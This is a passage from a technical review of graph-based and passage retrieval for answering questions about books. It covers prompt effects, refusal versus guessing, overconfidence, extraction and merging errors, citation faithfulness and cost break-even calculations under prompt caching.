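Canedo warns that the experiment can't measure whether the instruction lowers accuracy when the right facts are there, although the top row seems to show that it does. The strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, while the other prompt allowed free text. The scoring program looked for the fixed format first and had a fallback method for reading free text. On the same responses, the instruction appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 with the fallback and raise it by 0.039 without the fallback, and both results were statistically significant.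 Unequal answer formats caused a similar problem in the comparison of RAGU and HippoRAG 2.

Canedo also retracted an earlier finding. In an early version of the experiment, only the models with a graph were told to use only the supplied facts, while those without one could answer from memory. The graph appeared to lower F1 by 0.338 on questions that require four steps. When both groups got the same instruction, the graph raised F1 by 0.147, although with only 12 such questions this could be chance. A closed-book score measures memory only if the prompt allows the model to use it. Comparing that score with one from a prompt that forbids memory mixes the effect of the text with that of the instruction.

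### Related but insufficient evidence

Irrelevant facts did little harm in Canedo's experiment as long as the needed ones were present. When he kept the needed facts and replaced all the others with facts from an unrelated question, F1 changed by only 0.003. Missing evidence is much more damaging, and a model may fail to detect that it is missing when the rest of the prompt is on topic.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the supplied text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can apply this check without a reference answer. For example, a passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't show where Bob was born. The passage becomes sufficient if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 115 hard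 examples by this definition with 93% accuracy.

By the same definition, the text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions the team used from MuSiQue, a set whose questions require combining several facts. Strong models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. Yet models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient text. This included some questions they couldn't answer without any text, which suggests that an incomplete passage can help a model recall a fact or narrow down a guess.

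### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Chen, An and colleagues tested PAGE-RAG on one book by Baudrillard and one by García Márquez, with 12 unanswerable questions for each. The table shows how many of these 24 questions each system correctly refused to answer.

| System | Baudrillard | García Márquez | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAGE-RAG | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| LightRAG | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| GraphRAG | 11 | 9 | 20 |
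| Passage retrieval | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Passage retrieval did clearly worse than the three graph systems, whose scores are too close to rank on 24 questions. The graph may not be the reason, because PAGE-RAG's correct refusals fell from 24 to 4 when it kept its graph but ran without its evidence check. (The paper also says that 22 of the 24 questions then received a substantive answer, which is inconsistent with four correct refusals.) The same check could be added to passage retrieval.

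Removing the check also raised accuracy on the 182 answerable questions from 90.1% (164 correct) to 95.1% (173 correct). This measure scores a refusal and a wrong answer both as zero, so guessing instead of refusing can raise accuracy but never lower it. It also leaves out the unanswerable questions, where any guess is wrong. Judged by this score alone, the check would therefore look harmful.

Counting a correct refusal as a right response changes the result. PAGE-RAG then gets 188 of all 206 questions right with the check and 177 without it. The outcome depends on the mix of questions. If u is the share of unanswerable questions, the check pays off when

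(20/24) · u > (9/182) · (1 − u)

because it gains 20 of every 24 unanswerable questions and loses 9 of every 182 answerable ones. This is true when u is more than about 5.6%, or one question in 18. A test with fewer unanswerable questions than that would favour the version that guesses.

This calculation still treats a wrong answer as no worse than a mistaken refusal. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the chance that a guess is right is p, guessing pays only when

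p − c · (1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 0, any guess is worthwhile. With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 3 the threshold is 75%. A low c might suit a reader checking a detail in a novel, but c should be much higher for a clause in a contract.

### Overconfident readers

Du, Hu and colleagues found that more overconfident models tended to be more accurate when given three passages (rank correlation of about 0.5), but less accurate when allowed up to eight searches (about −0.6). They measured overconfidence as the share of attempted answers that were wrong, leaving out refusals. Both correlations are imprecise because they come from only 16 model settings.

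The shares of wrong answers and refusals below, for models given three passages, come from combining this error rate with the accuracy scores.

| Model | Right, three passages | Wrong | Refused | Right, up to eight searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.8% | 32% | 19% | 50.1% |
| o4-mini | 52.3% | 17% | 30% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning | 47.6% | 7% | 46% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 6% | 51% | 52.9% |

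With three passages, Claude Opus 4 was slightly less accurate than GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly five times as many wrong answers. Claude Opus 4 is a much better choice here for someone who can't check every answer.

Repeated searching penalises overconfidence because a wrong answer ends the search. In a simplified model by Du, Hu and colleagues, each round gives a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability e, and otherwise the model searches again. With unlimited searches, the chance of ending on a right answer is

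a + (1 − a − e) · a + (1 − a − e)² · a + … = a / (a + e)

For example, a cautious reader might have a = 0.45 and e = 0.05, and an overconfident one a = 0.50 and e = 0.30. The overconfident reader does better in a single round, by 50% to 45%. With repeated searching, the cautious reader reaches 0.45/0.50 = 90% and the overconfident one 0.50/0.80 ≈ 63%. Real gains are smaller because a question that is hard in the first round is usually still hard in the next. Ability also matters, since o4-mini was more overconfident than Gemini 2.5 Flash but did better with both methods.

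These results don't show how overconfident the models were with the full book. The retrieval prompt allowed them to say that the passages were insufficient, but the full-context prompt didn't offer that option.

### Unsupported claims in longer answers

A model can answer a question and also add something unsupported, like the honey in Peter Rabbit's tea. FACTS Grounding tests for this by asking models to write long responses based on a supplied document. *Thomson* (2026) uses a version with 860 items and describes two scoring stages. The first disqualifies responses that don't address the request, so that a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. In the second, three judge models each decide whether the response is grounded, with no partial credit.

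Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues published results for 15 models in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (December 2025). The table shows some of these results, along with scores for answering factual questions from memory.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
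| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Even the best model failed about a quarter of the time, but all-or-nothing scoring penalizes long responses. If each of ten claims has an independent 97% chance of being supported, all ten are supported only 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74% of the time.

Knowing more facts and sticking to a document are different abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as well grounded as Gemini 3 Pro but recalled far fewer facts. Newer models weren't always better grounded, since Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored well below GPT-5. The models in the table are at least a year old, and current ones may do better.

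### The cost of refusing

A stricter system also refuses questions that the book does answer. In PAGE-RAG, the evidence check lost nine right answers out of 182, a small loss compared with the 20 correct refusals it added. The loss can be much larger when the search is poor. In QASPER-MP, the test on research papers by Banerjee and colleagues, models refused 24% to 40% of the answerable questions with retrieval and 13% to 18% with the full papers. Training a model to refuse can have the same drawback. When Joren and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Mistral 3 to do so, it refused more often but gave fewer correct answers.

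Their better method leaves the reader unchanged and adds a small model that determines when the reader should answer, based on the reader's confidence and whether the text seems sufficient. Among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%. The user can adjust the threshold for answering to choose how many questions to leave unanswered in exchange for fewer mistakes.

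A refusal after retrieval is weak evidence that the book lacks the answer, because the model was given only the selected passages. With three passages, Claude Opus 4 refused to answer 46% of the questions in SagaScale, although a manual check of 100 questions found that all of them could be answered from the novels. Telling a user "the book doesn't say" could therefore mislead them, so the system should say that the passages it found don't contain the answer.

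## Where do graph pipelines lose or distort the answer?

A graph pipeline extracts triples from the book, merges names, matches the question to nodes, selects text and passes it to a reader. Any of these steps can go wrong. Lin's system for *Dream of the Red Chamber* and Zhang and Marfurt's GroundedKG-RAG provide examples for most of them.

### Extraction

Lin had a language model extract triples from the novel one chapter at a time, with a quotation and a chapter number for each triple. But the prompt didn't include the text's chapter number, and its example output contained "chapter: 1". In 54 of the 120 chapters, the model copied the 1 from the example, so 1,099 of about 2,500 triples had the wrong chapter number.

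A person reading these triples would probably not notice the wrong chapter labels, because the relations and quotations could still be right. But the labels cause errors on questions about time. If a question asks what happened after the jade was lost, the program searches only the later chapters and skips every late triple labelled as chapter 1.

A program corrected the chapter labels by searching the novel for each quotation and recording the chapter where it appeared. This fixed all 1,099 labels without another call to a language model, but it was possible only because the system had stored the novel's own words. Another 64 quotations matched no chapter exactly. Lin later used the same prompt on three chapters of *Camel Xiangzi*, a modern novel, and all 27 items from chapters 12 and 23 were labelled as chapter 1, so the fault was in the prompt rather than the first novel.

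Missing triples are harder to repair. The model extracted only about 20 triples per chapter, although each chapter has several thousand characters. During development, Lin tried three questions about time, and for two of them the graph didn't contain the needed evidence, so no search of it could have found the evidence.

Lin then raised the limit to about 50 triples by processing each chapter in two halves. On 104 development questions, the share of answers with word-for-word citations from the right chapters rose from 47% to 64%, but the share accepted by a model judge barely changed, from 18.9% to 19.6%. The search reached the right chapters more often but still picked the wrong passages there. A better ranking method raised the share accepted to 54.5%, so ranking had been the bigger problem.

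The graph also contained false information. An expert check of 98 extracted items from three chapters found 10 that were wrong and another 17 that needed smaller corrections. Among other errors, the model had recorded an in-law as a spouse and a grandparent as a parent, and had swapped two characters' sleeping quarters. Lin's rules against impossible relations flagged none of the ten. Such rules can catch a man recorded as his own ancestor, but they miss false relations that are still possible, such as a grandmother recorded as a mother.

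### Merging

Characters in a novel can have many names. Wang Xifeng, a central figure in *Dream of the Red Chamber*, is also called Fengjie, Sister Feng and Second Mistress Lian. If the pipeline doesn't merge these names, it splits the facts about her across separate nodes.

Lin's program merged two nodes when a name for one matched the main label of the other, which reduced 1,105 nodes to 774. The names included general terms such as "aunt", "second master" and "mistress", so the program merged different people. In one case it merged four minor characters into a fifth. Lin then stopped such terms from triggering a merge but kept them available for searches. An expert review also flagged five wrong merges, one of which combined three princely titles. Lin has not measured how common wrong merges are.

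Merging two entities by mistake can produce a false answer from true triples. Suppose one "aunt" in a novel raised the hero and another "aunt" poisoned her husband. If both women share a node, a search can return the false answer that the woman who raised the hero poisoned her husband. Each quotation behind that answer is genuine, so a word-for-word citation check would not catch the error.

### What missing triples cost

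Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, deleted triples from Freebase, a large graph of general knowledge, and measured the effect on RoG, ToG and G-Retriever. RoG is the system Dell'Oro tested with altered facts. ToG uses a language model to explore the graph step by step, and G-Retriever selects a small connected part of it.

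In one condition, the team deleted triples at random. In another, they deleted one triple from one of the shortest chains of triples linking each question's subject to an answer. The table shows the average share of the reference answers that each system gave on WebQSP, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Graph | RoG | ToG | G-Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.8% | 44.2% | 53.4% |
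| 20% of triples deleted at random | 72.2% | 41.6% | 50.9% |
| One triple deleted from one chain | 65.4% | 38.3% | 49.4% |
| No graph | 50.5% | 34.6% | 29.7% |

The complete graph adds 26 points to RoG's score. Deleting one well-chosen triple per question removes 11 of those points, more than twice the loss from deleting a fifth of the graph. A graph can therefore be nearly complete and still fail on a particular question.

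Other paths to the answer often remained in the graph, but the systems didn't always use them. One question was which country Justin Bieber was born in. After Zhou and colleagues deleted the triple that gave his nationality, the graph still recorded that he was born in London and that this London is in Canada. RoG answered "London" and G-Retriever gave the province, Ontario.

These losses may understate the problem for a private document. The models knew many of the Freebase answers from training, as the bottom row shows, which partly made up for the missing triples. Omissions in a graph made from a novel are also unlikely to be random, because a program is more likely to miss a relation that the author only implies.

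### What false triples and badly sized units cost

Nishida and colleagues measured how extraction quality affects GraphRAG. They used 384 questions about biomedical abstracts and 384 about Wikipedia articles. Each question has at least two right answers, and the score is the share of all right answers that the system returns.

People had annotated these texts with the correct triples. The team compared a graph made from those annotations with two automatic ones, one built by small models trained on annotated examples and the other by GPT-4o-mini, given three examples in its prompt. Precision is the share of extracted relations that match the annotations, and recall is the share of annotated relations that each method found.

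| Texts | Source of the triples | Precision | Recall | Right answers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Human annotation | 100% | 100% | 11.7% |
| | Small trained models | 66.0% | 70.2% | 7.7% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 38.2% | 90.2% | 4.8% |
| Wikipedia | Human annotation | 100% | 100% | 18.3% |
| | Small trained models | 66.5% | 58.9% | 18.2% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 10.8% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

On the biomedical abstracts, GPT-4o-mini found more of the relations than the trained models did, but most of what it extracted was wrong, and its graph led to the worst answers. Raising a limit on triples can therefore make answers worse if most of the extra triples are false. The trained models aren't an easy alternative for a novel, because they learned from hundreds of annotated texts of the same kind as the abstracts.

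Even the perfect triples gave poor answers here, which suggests a problem later in the pipeline. GraphRAG divides its graph into communities and searches reports on them. Nishida and colleagues tried three unit sizes, each with model-written and template reports. This table shows the results for the biomedical questions, all using human-annotated triples.

| Unit | Average number of nodes | Right answers, model-written reports | Right answers, template reports |
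|---|---|---|---|
| Community found by the Leiden algorithm | 9.6 | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| One node and its direct neighbours | 4.9 | 33.5% | 56.7% |
| A single triple | 2.0 | 24.7% | 28.6% |

The middle size worked best. In a large community, the needed fact is one of many in a broad report, so a search may not find it. Single triples are easy to find, but they separate facts that a question needs together, such as all the diseases one drug can cause. The sizes ranked in the same order for Wikipedia, although the differences were much smaller.

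Template reports scored higher at every size because the model-written ones left facts out. The best score, 56.7%, also depends on human-annotated triples, and replacing them with GPT-4o-mini's cut it to 28.0%. One passage in the paper attributes the 56.7% to the trained models, but the tables contradict this. The scores show that false triples displace true ones, but they don't measure how often a false triple ends up in an answer, because they don't penalise wrong answers given alongside right ones.

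### Matching and filtering

The search can miss a fact even when the graph contains it. One question in Zhang and Marfurt's error analysis is what happened to the young rabbits' father, and the reference answer is that Mrs McGregor baked him into a pie. The program searched for nodes similar to "to the young rabbits' father" and found the rabbits' mother, the book's title and Peter's cousin Benjamin Bunny. It selected eight sentences, probably without the one about the pie, and the reader answered that the text does not mention the father.

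Zhang and Marfurt count this as an error in building the graph, because better nodes would have made the match possible. The labels in the example are whole phrases, as in an SRL graph, so AMR's single-concept nodes might have helped.

A filter can also remove the right sentence after the search has found it. Another question is what Peter did after arriving home. In Zhang and Marfurt's paraphrase, Peter arrives home exhausted in one sentence, and in another he gets some food and runs to bed because he is too exhausted. Only the second sentence answers the question, but their similarity filter dropped it and kept the first.

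A crude calculation shows why. If each sentence is represented by its main words, the cosine between two sentences is the number of words they share divided by the square root of the product of their word counts. The question has four main words (Peter, do, arrive, home). The first sentence also has four (Peter, arrive, home, exhausted) and shares three with the question. The second has six (Peter, get, food, run, bed, exhausted) and shares only one.

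cos(question, first sentence) = 3 / √(4 · 4) = 0.75

cos(question, second sentence) = 1 / √(4 · 6) ≈ 0.20

Any threshold between 0.20 and 0.75 keeps the useless sentence and drops the answer. Real embeddings can recognise related meanings, but the most similar sentence is still often one that repeats the question, while an answer has to add something the question doesn't contain. The filter that counts matched nodes also fails, because a sentence with mostly new information matches few of the question's concepts.

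### Reading the selected text

When asked what Peter has for dinner after getting home, the reader answered "Bread and milk and blackberries", which is what his sisters had. The search had retrieved 36 sentences, including the one about Peter's camomile tea. The sentence about the sisters contains the words "for supper", while the one about the tea doesn't name a meal. Zhang and Marfurt list this as a retrieval error and recommend both better filtering and a stronger reader. It is better described as a reading error, since the right sentence was in the prompt, and the filter they tested might well have removed that sentence. The reference answer is also debatable, because a dose of camomile tea is barely a meal.

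In the third case, the question is where Peter sees his lost clothing. The search again returned 36 sentences, including the one in which Mr McGregor hangs up the jacket and shoes as a scarecrow. The reader answered "In the tool-shed", which is wrong, since that is where Peter hides during the chase. The question also has a false premise, because Peter runs home without looking behind him and nothing in the tale suggests that he sees the scarecrow. NarrativeQA's questions come from summaries, so the summary may have introduced this detail. The best answer would say where the clothes are and point out that the tale doesn't describe Peter seeing them.

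Reading errors seem to be common across graph systems. Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026), in *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, tested KET-RAG, a cheaper variant of GraphRAG, on 500 questions from each of three datasets that require combining facts. The retrieved text contained the reference answer for 77% to 91% of the questions, but the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B answered only 35% to 78% correctly. In 73% to 84% of the errors, the answer was in the prompt. In *TaSR-RAG* (2026), which matches questions to triples, 64.5% of failures came after search and ranking.

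Zarrinkia and colleagues probably overestimate the share of errors caused by the reader model. They only check whether the answer itself appears in about 10,000 tokens of retrieved text. An answer such as "London" could easily appear in that much text without the facts that connect it to the question.

Results improved when the prompt made the model write the question as a chain of triples with blanks and then fill in the blanks from the text. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 48.8% to 61.0%. A second change cut the retrieved text by about 60%, giving priority to material within three steps of the question's entities in the graph. Unlike a similarity filter, this can keep a sentence that doesn't resemble the question. With the ordinary prompt, the shorter text lowered the small Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on all three datasets. With the chain prompt, it helped, raising the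 small model's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 45.6% to 55.8%.

### Do the citations explain the answer?

A correct answer can come with the wrong evidence. Lin checked whether the evidence cited in 120 test answers contained the two passages the testers had listed for each question. In 35 answers it contained both, and the judge accepted all 35. In 37 it contained only one. Another 31 answers quoted the right chapters word for word but included neither passage, and the judge still scored them at 89%. In 16 more, the evidence contained neither passage and wasn't fully verbatim, and the judge scored them at 38%. The last answer was empty because of a technical fault.

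The group of 31 passed Lin's citation check, which tests only whether a quotation is genuine. Some of these citations may be good, since a novel can state a fact more than once. In other cases, the model may have answered from memory or from another part of the prompt, and then quoted a passage that doesn't support the answer.

A model's answer can contradict the evidence it quotes. Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Beyond Alternative Text*, tested very small models on prepared descriptions of scientific papers. When asked which of two gravitational-wave detectors recorded a signal first, a model with 0.8 billion parameters quoted evidence with the correct order but answered with the reverse. Such small models are more prone to this mistake than a leading model, but a user who only checks that a citation exists would miss it in either case.

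When a model explores the graph on its own, its citations may also leave out material that affected its answer. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) had Mistral Small 4 search a graph made from Wikipedia paragraphs. The model typically visited 10 to 12 entities per question and cited about two. The team then removed parts of the graph and asked the same questions again.

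The table shows the number of right answers out of 25 for three versions of the system. The first had no special rules, the second had to submit its evidence for checking before it could answer, and the third could cite only entities it had visited.

| Change to the graph | No special rules | Evidence first | Visited only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Cited entities removed | 9 | 8 | 10 |
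| The same number of uncited items removed at random | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Everything except the cited entities removed | 17 | 7 | 6 |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 17 | 17 | 15 |

The citations clearly matter, since each version lost 8 to 12 right answers when the cited entities were removed and at most one when entities were removed at random. But the two stricter versions also lost about two-thirds of their right answers when only the cited entities were left. When Terrenzi and colleagues restored the rest of the graph but kept the text of uncited entities hidden, those versions recovered to 15 and 16 right answers. Much of the missing information was evidently in the names and links.

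The bottom row shows the direct test of visited but uncited entities, which gives weaker evidence. Removing these entities changed 32% to 44% of all answers, right or wrong. Random removal changed 31% to 36%, although it took out far fewer entities. The team reports no repeat run on the unchanged graph, so some of these changes may be variation between runs. Accuracy fell by only two or three questions per version. The study had 30 questions, and the team excluded five that the model could answer from memory.

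When answering a question about *Robinson Crusoe*, a model might follow one link from Crusoe to Friday and another from Friday to the man in the canoe, then cite only the canoe scene. That scene is relevant, but someone checking the answer also needs the passage that connects Crusoe to Friday.

### Finding the step that failed

The same wrong answer can have several causes. *Ex-GraphRAG* (2026) lists a missed starting node, a badly connected selection, wrongly weighted evidence and a reader model that doesn't use the evidence. *RAGExplorer* (2026) runs a fixed series of checks on each wrong answer and classifies it by the first check it fails. A similar series works for a graph made from a book. The tester first has to confirm that the book answers the question, which would have caught the problem with Peter's clothes.

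| Check | How to test it | What a failure calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Is the fact in the graph? | Find the sentence in the book and see whether the right nodes and edges point to it | More complete or more accurate extraction, corrected merges, or a search of the original passages alongside the graph |
| Did the search return the sentence? | Look for it in the text sent to the reader, before and after any filter | Better node labels, more matches, better ranking, or a looser filter |
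| Did the reader use it? | Give the reader that sentence alone and ask again | If the answer is now right, less distracting text or a more structured prompt; if it is still wrong, a stronger reader |
| Does the citation support the answer? | Compare every claim with the cited text | Citations for each claim, including the facts that connect one passage to the next |

For questions that require several facts, each fact has to pass the first two checks. *RAGExplorer* is more lenient and accepts a search that returns at least 70% of the evidence sentences, so a search could pass with three of the four sentences a question needs. The answer may depend on the missing sentence.

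A tester who stops at the first failure also misses later ones. When Lin added more triples, the evidence was available more often, but the ranking still chose the wrong passages and the judge's score hardly changed. The tester should therefore rerun the same questions through every check after each repair. The last check should cover correct answers too, because most of Lin's 31 answers that cited neither expected passage would have passed a test of accuracy alone.

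## What does each approach cost, and how can a system choose between them?

Full-context prompting costs nothing to set up, but the model has to process the whole book for every question. A graph is expensive to build, but each question afterwards is cheap. Which approach costs less overall depends on how many questions people ask about the same book and what the provider charges to process it again.

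### Building and answering

Chen, An and colleagues measured both costs for the four systems in their test of PAGE-RAG. The table shows their figures for *One Hundred Years of Solitude*.

| System | Tokens to build the index | Tokens per question | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval | 0 | 6,215 | 15.4 s |
| PAGE-RAG | 1.85 million | 7,052 | 16.3 s |
| LightRAG | 1.78 million | 15,305 | 48.4 s |
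| GraphRAG | 4.41 million | 3,142 | 8.5 s |

The novel has roughly 200,000 tokens in English, so PAGE-RAG used about nine times that many to build its graph, and GraphRAG about 22 times. Passage retrieval needs only a small embedding model to build its index. It also used fewer tokens per question than PAGE-RAG, so PAGE-RAG can't make up for the extra tokens it used to build the graph. Better answers would have to justify those tokens, and PAGE-RAG led by at most four answers out of 182 across the two books.

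GraphRAG answered fewer questions correctly than passage retrieval. It used about 3,000 fewer tokens per question, but it would have to answer more than 1,400 questions before those savings offset the tokens used to build its graph. Its token use also depends on the type of question. On broad questions about a collection of 61 documents, it used 136,509 tokens and took 38.7 seconds per question, while PAGE-RAG used 1,956 tokens and took 13.4 seconds.

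Chen, An and colleagues did not measure how long full-text prompting took. Long prompts can be very slow to process on a personal computer, though providers' data centres are much faster. Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”* includes a test in which a small Qwen model on an Apple M2 Ultra took 350 seconds to process 120,000 tokens before it began to answer. At that speed, a 7,000-token prompt would take about 20 seconds.

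GroundedKG-RAG is cheap to build and expensive to query, the opposite of GraphRAG. Building the graph uses no language-model tokens, because Zhang and Marfurt ran small parsers on one rented graphics processor, an NVIDIA T4 or L4. Answering a question is expensive because the search returns about a third of a long novel. Zhang and Marfurt describe the system as cheaper than full-context prompting but report neither times nor prices.

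### The break-even point

Let B be the tokens needed to build the graph, L the length of the full text and q the tokens per question with retrieval. After N questions, the graph has used B + N · q tokens and full-context prompting N · L. The two are equal when

N = B / (L − q)

For a 200,000-token novel and PAGE-RAG's figures, this gives

N = 1,850,000 / (200,000 − 7,052) ≈ 9.6

so the graph becomes cheaper at the tenth question.

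This assumes that the provider charges the full price every time. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the processed form of the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. The book therefore has to come first and the question last. If c is the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal price, the formula becomes

N = B / (c · L − q)

If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, the novel costs as much as 20,000 new tokens, and PAGE-RAG's break-even point rises to 143 questions. Retrieved passages differ from question to question, so caching reduces their cost very little.

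### Prices in late 2026

A tenth is no longer the lowest rate. The table lists prices in dollars per million input tokens, taken from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The last column is the cost of rereading a cached 200,000-token novel.

| Model | New text | Writing to the cache | Cached text | Rereading the novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 for 5 minutes, $16 for 1 hour | $0.20 | $0.04 |
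| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 for 5 minutes, $8 for 1 hour | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $2.50 for 5 minutes, $4 for 1 hour | $0.10 | $0.02 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 for 30 minutes, $20 for 12 hours | $0.40 | $0.08 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $2.50 for 30 minutes, $5 for 12 hours | $0.10 | $0.02 |

Cached text costs a fortieth of the normal price with Claude Fable 5.2 and a twentieth with the other four models. For one of its cheaper models, Google charges a tenth of the normal price ($0.075 instead of $0.75), plus $0.50 per million tokens for each hour of storage. These three prices double on January 1, 2027.

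The discount has a large effect on the break-even point, shown here in questions about a 200,000-token novel.

| Price of cached text | PAGE-RAG | LightRAG | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 10 | 10 | 23 |
| A tenth | 143 | 380 | 262 |
| A twentieth | 628 | Never | 644 |
| A fortieth | Never | Never | 2,374 |

"Never" means a question costs more with the graph than with the cached book. When cached tokens cost a fortieth as much as new ones, the whole novel costs as much as 5,000 new tokens, which is less than PAGE-RAG's 7,052 or passage retrieval's 6,215.

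Retrieval saves money on each question only if q is smaller than c · L. When cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, GroundedKG-RAG doesn't save money, because it retrieves a third of a long book. Neither does a 30,000-token selection from a 200,000-token novel, which is about the size that worked best for GPT-4o. The larger selections that improve accuracy can therefore cost more than prompting with the whole cached book.

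Caching discounts were much smaller when the first graph systems appeared. According to Willison, Google's first caching offer, in May 2024, only halved the price of repeated text and charged $4.50 per million tokens for each hour of storage. At half price, PAGE-RAG would break even after 20 questions, even without counting storage. General price cuts don't change the break-even point, because they make building the graph cheaper by the same proportion. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, gives an input price of $8, down from $10 for the previous version.

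Some models cost more per token when the prompt is long. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, for prompts above 272,000 tokens, and Google does the same for one Pro model above 200,000. English novels in SagaScale average over 250,000 tokens, which is above Google's threshold and close to OpenAI's. Anthropic's only current model with such a surcharge is Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest, which costs five times as much per token above 100,000.

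### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits the first reading of the book, which costs more than normal because the provider also has to store the result. This matters a great deal if questions come in separate sessions. Suppose a reader asks Claude Fable 5.2 ten questions within an hour, then does the same on other days. In each session, writing the novel to the one-hour cache costs as much as 400,000 new tokens, and the nine later questions cost 5,000 each, for a total of 445,000. PAGE-RAG would use about 70,500. Saving about 374,500 tokens per session would cover the cost of building the graph in the fifth session, although the table lists "never" for this model.

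Passage retrieval has no upfront build cost, so other approaches rarely cost less. Caching the novel would be cheaper only if more than 300 questions arrived within the hour.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both cost $40 per million output tokens, five times their input price. A 1,000-token answer from Claude Fable 5.2 costs 4 cents, as much as rereading the whole cached novel. Answers cost about the same with either approach, unless the model reasons for longer over a long prompt, but building a graph also produces a lot of output. Chen, An and colleagues don't separate input from output in their token counts. If a fifth of the 1.85 million tokens were output, the build would cost 1.8 times as much as the formula gives, and the break-even point without caching would rise from 10 questions to 18.

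A cheaper model can build the graph. If every token is priced as input, the build would cost $14.80 with Claude Fable 5.2 and about 19 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5. But the cheaper model may build a worse graph, as when GPT-4o-mini produced false triples that lowered GraphRAG's scores. Anthropic also halves its prices for work that can wait, a discount better suited to building a graph than to answering a user.

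Finally, the choice depends on how often a document changes. If a system rebuilds the whole graph for each new version of a contract, each version has to attract enough questions to justify the rebuild. With a break-even point of ten questions, a contract that changes weekly and gets five questions a week would never reach it. A system that updates only the affected nodes would need fewer questions per update to break even.

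### Searching repeatedly

Agentic retrieval can use more tokens than it seems to, because the model usually rereads everything it has found after each search. If each of eight searches adds 1,500 tokens, the reader gets 12,000 tokens of text, but the model processes

1,500 · (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 54,000

tokens in total. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues measured far higher totals with their medical database. A single graph-and-text search used 49,100 tokens per question, an agent that searched descriptions used 237,000, and an agent with an added graph tool used 466,000. The two agents used more tokens on one question than there are in a 200,000-token novel. On a question about prostate cancer in California, one agent searched 13 times and overflowed its context window five times.

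Much of this token use is avoidable. A list of triples repeats both items' names for every relation between them, and repeated searches often return the same text. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues grouped the relations between each pair and removed duplicates. This cut the single graph search from 49,100 tokens to 23,000, while the share of questions with the right first item fell by less than one percentage point. The agent with the graph tool still used 352,000 tokens after these changes, more than the length of most novels.

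### Trying retrieval first

A system can use different approaches for different questions. Self-Route, which Zhuowan Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, first retrieves passages and lets the language model either answer from them or mark the question as unanswerable. It sends the full text only in the second case.

This works well if the reader can detect when evidence is missing. An overconfident reader gives a wrong answer without the system ever checking the full text, while an overcautious one causes too many questions to be sent there. On SagaScale, Self-Route would have accepted many wrong answers from GPT-4.1-mini. With the more cautious Claude Opus 4, it would have sent nearly half of the questions to the full text.

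LaRA, a 2025 benchmark, compares retrieval with the full text and finds that neither is best for everything. In *Route Before Retrieve* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues summarise LaRA and similar tests as showing that the full text is better for comparisons and complex reasoning, while retrieval is better for finding single facts and recognising unanswerable questions. They also say that retrieval works better on loosely structured texts such as novels. SagaScale's results contradict this for strong models, which did much better with the whole novel.

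### Choosing before the search

Chen, Li and colleagues built a router called Pre-Route, which chooses between retrieval and the full text before any search takes place. A language model receives the question and its type, the document's title, type, length and opening lines, and details of the retrieval system and the model that will answer. It uses written guidelines to assess what the task requires, whether the evidence is likely to be in one place or scattered, whether the text fits in the context window, and how capable the answering model is. It then outputs its choice with reasons.

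The table shows average scores on LaRA, from 0 to 4. The percentages are the share of questions each router sent to the full text. The numbers in the Qwen3 names are billions of parameters. Pre-Route used Qwen3-235B for routing.

| Reader | Always retrieval | Always full text | Self-Route | Pre-Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.70 | 2.13 | 2.22 (34%) | 2.71 (5%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.13 | 2.98 | 3.04 (28%) | 3.16 (22%) |
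| Qwen3-30B | 3.18 | 3.37 | 3.20 (34%) | 3.31 (34%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.39 (41%) | 3.47 (29%) |
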